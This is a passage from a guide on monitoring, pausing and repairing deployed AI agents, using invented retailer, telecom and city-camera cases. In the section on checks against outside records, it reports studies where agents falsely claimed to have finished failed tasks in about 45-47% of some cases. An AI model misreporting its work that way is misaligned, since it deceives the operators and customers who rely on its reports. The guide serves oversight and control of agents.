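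### How delay multiplies the harm

A simple formula estimates how many people an unnoticed fault affects:

people affected = actions per hour × error share × hours unnoticed

The invented retailer sends 48,000 messages a day, or 2,000 an hour on average. Suppose that 3% of them are wrong, and take the shortest and longest silences in Wu's study:

2,000 × 0.03 × 13 = 780 people
2,000 × 0.03 × 1,440 = 86,400 people in 60 days

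The formula counts each wrong message as reaching a different customer. The retailer has only 200,000 customers, so over 60 days some would receive several wrong messages. If the errors fell at random, about 71,000 customers would receive at least one. The formula is close enough for short delays.

Detecting the fault in half the time reduces the harm as much as halving the error share, and it is often easier. If the retailer wants at most 100 people affected, it has to detect the fault within 100 ÷ (2,000 × 0.03) hours, or about an hour and 40 minutes. A weekly reading session is far too slow, so the retailer needs automatic monitoring as well.

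### A monitoring routine

**Live test cases** are invented requests with known correct answers that the company sends through the live system alongside real ones. For example, a fictitious telecom customer could write every hour to say that she has been charged twice. The correct outcome is no refund, because she has two phone lines. Her messages should not reveal that they are a test, and software outside the agent cancels any payment to her account.

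Repeating one test case is enough to catch a fault that affects every request of its kind, such as a misread bill format. But if 3% of requests go wrong at random, the company needs 99 varied test cases for a 95% chance of seeing a failure (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.97). Running one an hour would take about four days, during which the fault at the retailer would affect about 5,900 people. Running 20 an hour would take about five hours, and the fault would affect about 300.

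**Checks against outside records.** An agent's claim that it has finished a job is weak evidence that it has. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 simulated customer service conversations. When the agent failed, it still claimed success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. The share was only 3% in telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This doesn't prove that independent checking reduced false claims, because the telecom tasks were also of a different kind.

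AI judges that read the conversations were poor at spotting the false claims. When both flagged the same number of cases, a simple program trained on word patterns found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge. The telecom company can check for false refund claims without judging language, by comparing every refund the agent reports with the payment system's records. It should also look for payments that match no customer request.

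The outside records can mislead too. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research databases that software can query. Eleven answered at least one faulty request with a plausible but wrong result and no error message. Some ignored filters with incorrect names, and one count was 691 times too large.

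Suppose the retailer's agent asks how many of 60,000 coat buyers have not opted out of marketing, but gets the filter's name wrong. The database ignores the filter and returns all 60,000. The runtime can catch this by also asking for the buyers who *have* opted out, since the two answers must add up to the total:

Filter works: 54,000 + 6,000 = 60,000
Filter ignored: 60,000 + 60,000 ≠ 60,000

Dip and colleagues found that warning the agent about a failed check barely helped. With faulty databases, seven open models gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time without protection and 70.1% with a warning. When the runtime withheld the suspect number, the rate fell to 1.7%. The agents mostly avoided errors by reporting that they couldn't determine the answer, so someone still had to find the right one. A monitoring check should therefore be able to block an action, and each blocked case should go to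 someone who can resolve it.

An error alarm can't detect a job that never started. Shapira and colleagues noted that their agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes agents that leave a task unfinished without an error code or even a delay. Each scheduled job should report its completion to a separate system, which raises an alarm if the report doesn't arrive on time.

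Unusually low activity is also a warning, though an operator might mistake it for a quiet period. The city's network of 600 cameras would produce about 36 alerts an hour, so if they normally arrive fairly evenly, 20 minutes without one almost certainly means a fault.

The alarm must not depend on the system it monitors. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's study, a quiet-hours setting suppressed the emergency messages, a program recorded a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart program reported success without checking that it had worked. The telecom company could use an outside service that phones the manager on duty if the agent misses two test cases.

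**Cost and volume.** An alarm should go off before the agent reaches the caps on payments and messages, perhaps at 70% of each. A spending alarm alone would miss slow faults. The nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos* used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually charge), or under 7,000 a day, too few to stand out on most bills.

**Retesting after changes.** The company should rerun its collection of past requests whenever it changes the model, the instructions, a tool or the format of the data. It can then give the new version 5% of the work for a day before switching completely. Vendors sometimes update a model with little notice, so the company should also run a small part of the collection every day.

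Finally, staff need to test the monitoring by breaking something on purpose. Wu did this and found that 67 of the system's checks had been running empty commands for months and reporting success each time. The telecom company could switch off one scheduled job and check whether anyone gets a phone alert.

### Stopping the agent

A stop condition is a measurable threshold at which the deployer pauses the agent without further debate. The deployer has to set it before launch, because staff handling an incident in the middle of the night can easily find a reason to wait for more evidence.

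The threshold should be high enough that the error count rarely reaches it by chance. In the earlier review example, staff check 300 telecom cases a day and find 12 errors on average. If errors are independent, staff would find 18 or more about twice a month without any new fault, but 24 or more only about once every two years. It is therefore reasonable to pause the agent automatically at 24 errors and have someone look into the cause at 18. A single severe error should be enough to trigger the pause.

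| Invented deployment | Stop condition | What to pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City cameras | One camera sends 20 alerts in an hour | Alerts from that camera; an operator watches its picture |
| City cameras | The agent misses two staged events in a row | Reliance on the agent; operators watch the most dangerous streets |
| Clothing retailer | A test address on the suppression list receives a message | All marketing messages |
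| Telecom support | Two test cases in a row end in a wrong refund | Refunds |
| Telecom support | The agent cancels a line without approval | All account changes |

The next table follows an invented incident at the telecom company. A new bill format takes effect at midnight, and the agent starts mistakenly refunding customers who have two lines. It would make 500 of these errors over a full day.

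| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 01:00 | The hourly test customer receives a refund she isn't owed |
| 01:05 | An automatic repeat of the test fails too; the payment software blocks refunds and an outside service phones the manager on call |
| 01:15 | She confirms the pause; the agent still answers questions, and refund requests wait for staff |
| 01:30 | She has the logs, stored notes and software versions copied |
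| 08:00 | Staff list every refund since midnight to a customer with two lines |
| 10:00 | They correct the accounts and write to the customers |
| 14:00 | The data protection officer decides whether the company must report the incident |
| Next day | The repaired agent passes its tests and starts with a small share of refunds |

By 01:05 the agent has made about 23 wrong refunds. It would have made several hundred if the company had relied on the next morning's review.

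Someone with authority has to be reachable at all hours, with a deputy to call if that person doesn't answer within ten minutes. Any employee on duty should be able to pause the agent, but restarting it should take two named managers, so that the cautious choice is the easier one. At the retailer's rate of 60 wrong messages an hour, another person gets a wrong message for each minute that staff spend looking for permission to pause the agent.

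Yue's case showed that a pause shouldn't rely on telling the agent to stop. The company should block the agent's credentials and switch off the events that start new runs. It also has to stop anything the agent has already set in motion, such as messages waiting in the mailing service or background programs like those in *Agents of Chaos*.

When a fault is clearly confined to one kind of action, pausing only that action is usually better than pausing the whole agent. If nobody knows how far the fault extends, or if an attacker may have control, the company should stop the agent completely. Either way, it needs a manual fallback with enough staff, printed or separately stored instructions, and access to customer records that doesn't go through the agent. A fallback that nobody has practised may fail, so the company should run it for an hour every few months.

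Staff should copy the evidence before they repair anything, since a restart can erase it. They need the agent's stored notes as well as the usual logs. They also have to stop automatic deletion for the affected cases. The city, for instance, deletes clips after three days but must keep any clip that led officers to stop someone.

### Repairing the harm

The logs should identify everyone affected, including people who haven't complained. Staff can then deal with the most serious cases first. A customer who has lost her phone line needs it back within hours, but an incorrect credit can wait until morning. Each correction should have its own reference number, so a repeated attempt doesn't change the account twice.

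Staff also have to correct the agent's stored notes. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. For example, if the city withdraws a false alert, the agent's later summaries may still include it.

The company should tell people in plain words what went wrong, what it has corrected and whether they need to do anything. The message should come from a named team with a phone number, and a reply should reach a person. The company should pay any money it owes automatically, without requiring a claim form. It may be sensible to let customers keep small refunds they received by mistake, because they have done nothing wrong and may have spent the money.

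If the retailer has sent advertisements to people who opted out, it should send them only what the law requires and answer those who get in touch. A long apology by email would be another unwanted message, and including a discount code would be worse. Someone police stopped because of a false alert is owed much more, including a written correction, access to the evidence and a way to claim compensation.

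In the EU, a company must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Sending one customer's bill to another is a breach, but an unnecessary €38 refund probably isn't. From December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for uses such as police surveillance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately and then the authorities. The provider will normally have up to 15 days to report, and less for the most serious incidents. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

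Before restarting the agent, the company has to repair more than the immediate cause. Wu divides most incidents into a trigger, an amplifier that spread the fault and a concealer that hid it. In the telecom incident, the trigger was the new bill format. The amplifier was a refund tool that accepted the agent's reading of a bill without comparing the line numbers. If the test cases had not included a two-line customer, they could have been the concealer, and the fault would have lasted much longer. The bill format may change again next month, so fixing the tool matters more than teaching the agent about this one.

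Wu's record also shows that a single repair may achieve little. Two days after Wu corrected a missing line of code in one program, an automated tool introduced the same omission in eight others. The faults that didn't return were those for which Wu had written an automatic search of the whole system.

The telecom company should therefore recreate the fault on a copy of the system, confirm that the new check catches it, and then run its full collection of past requests. It needs about 600 refunds without an error to be reasonably sure that fewer than 0.5% are wrong. Until then, the agent can propose refunds for staff to approve.

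### When stopping or reversing does harm

Some operators will object that they can't simply switch off an agent people depend on. If the city turns off its camera agent for a night, it may miss a shooting. If the telecom company stops its agent at 02:40, a customer whose medical alarm has failed may reach nobody. Stopping an agent can also damage work in progress. Mastouri and colleagues found that all eight deployments they could assess on LangGraph's production server allowed 10 seconds for unfinished work before a forced shutdown, although the server was designed to take up to 180 seconds.

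Operators should not rely on a single off switch. In most cases the agent should refuse new work and finish or hand over what it has begun. It should stop immediately if the work in progress is causing the harm, as when it is deleting emails. A marketing agent can nearly always stop at once, since nobody is harmed if an advertisement arrives a day late.

The objection is weaker as an argument for letting a faulty agent continue. An agent that people need in an emergency can also fail because of a power cut or an outage at the model's provider, so the deployer needs a fallback in any case. A deployer that can't afford one employee on call for medical alarms shouldn't have given those calls to an agent.

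Unnecessary stops also have drawbacks. In *Agents of Chaos*, one owner shut down an agent, believing it was stuck in an endless exchange, but a person had been prompting it every few messages. Such mistakes are tolerable if restarting is quick and no work is lost. If false alarms become frequent, staff will start to ignore alarms, and the deployer should improve the measurement before raising the threshold.

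Undoing an agent's actions is often harder than stopping the agent. Nobody can unsend a message or undo an armed stop. Even when the company can restore its old data, doing so may cause more harm than the fault did. If an agent took 10,000 actions in a day and 500 were wrong, returning the whole database to its state at midnight would also erase the 9,500 correct ones. The company would lose its record of customers who changed their tariff or reported a stolen phone that day. Correcting the 500 errors one by one is slower but much safer.

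Going back to an earlier version of the agent has similar limits. The old version may not be able to read the new bills, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model it runs on. The company should test the old version on current data before an emergency, and keep the manual fallback in case neither version works.
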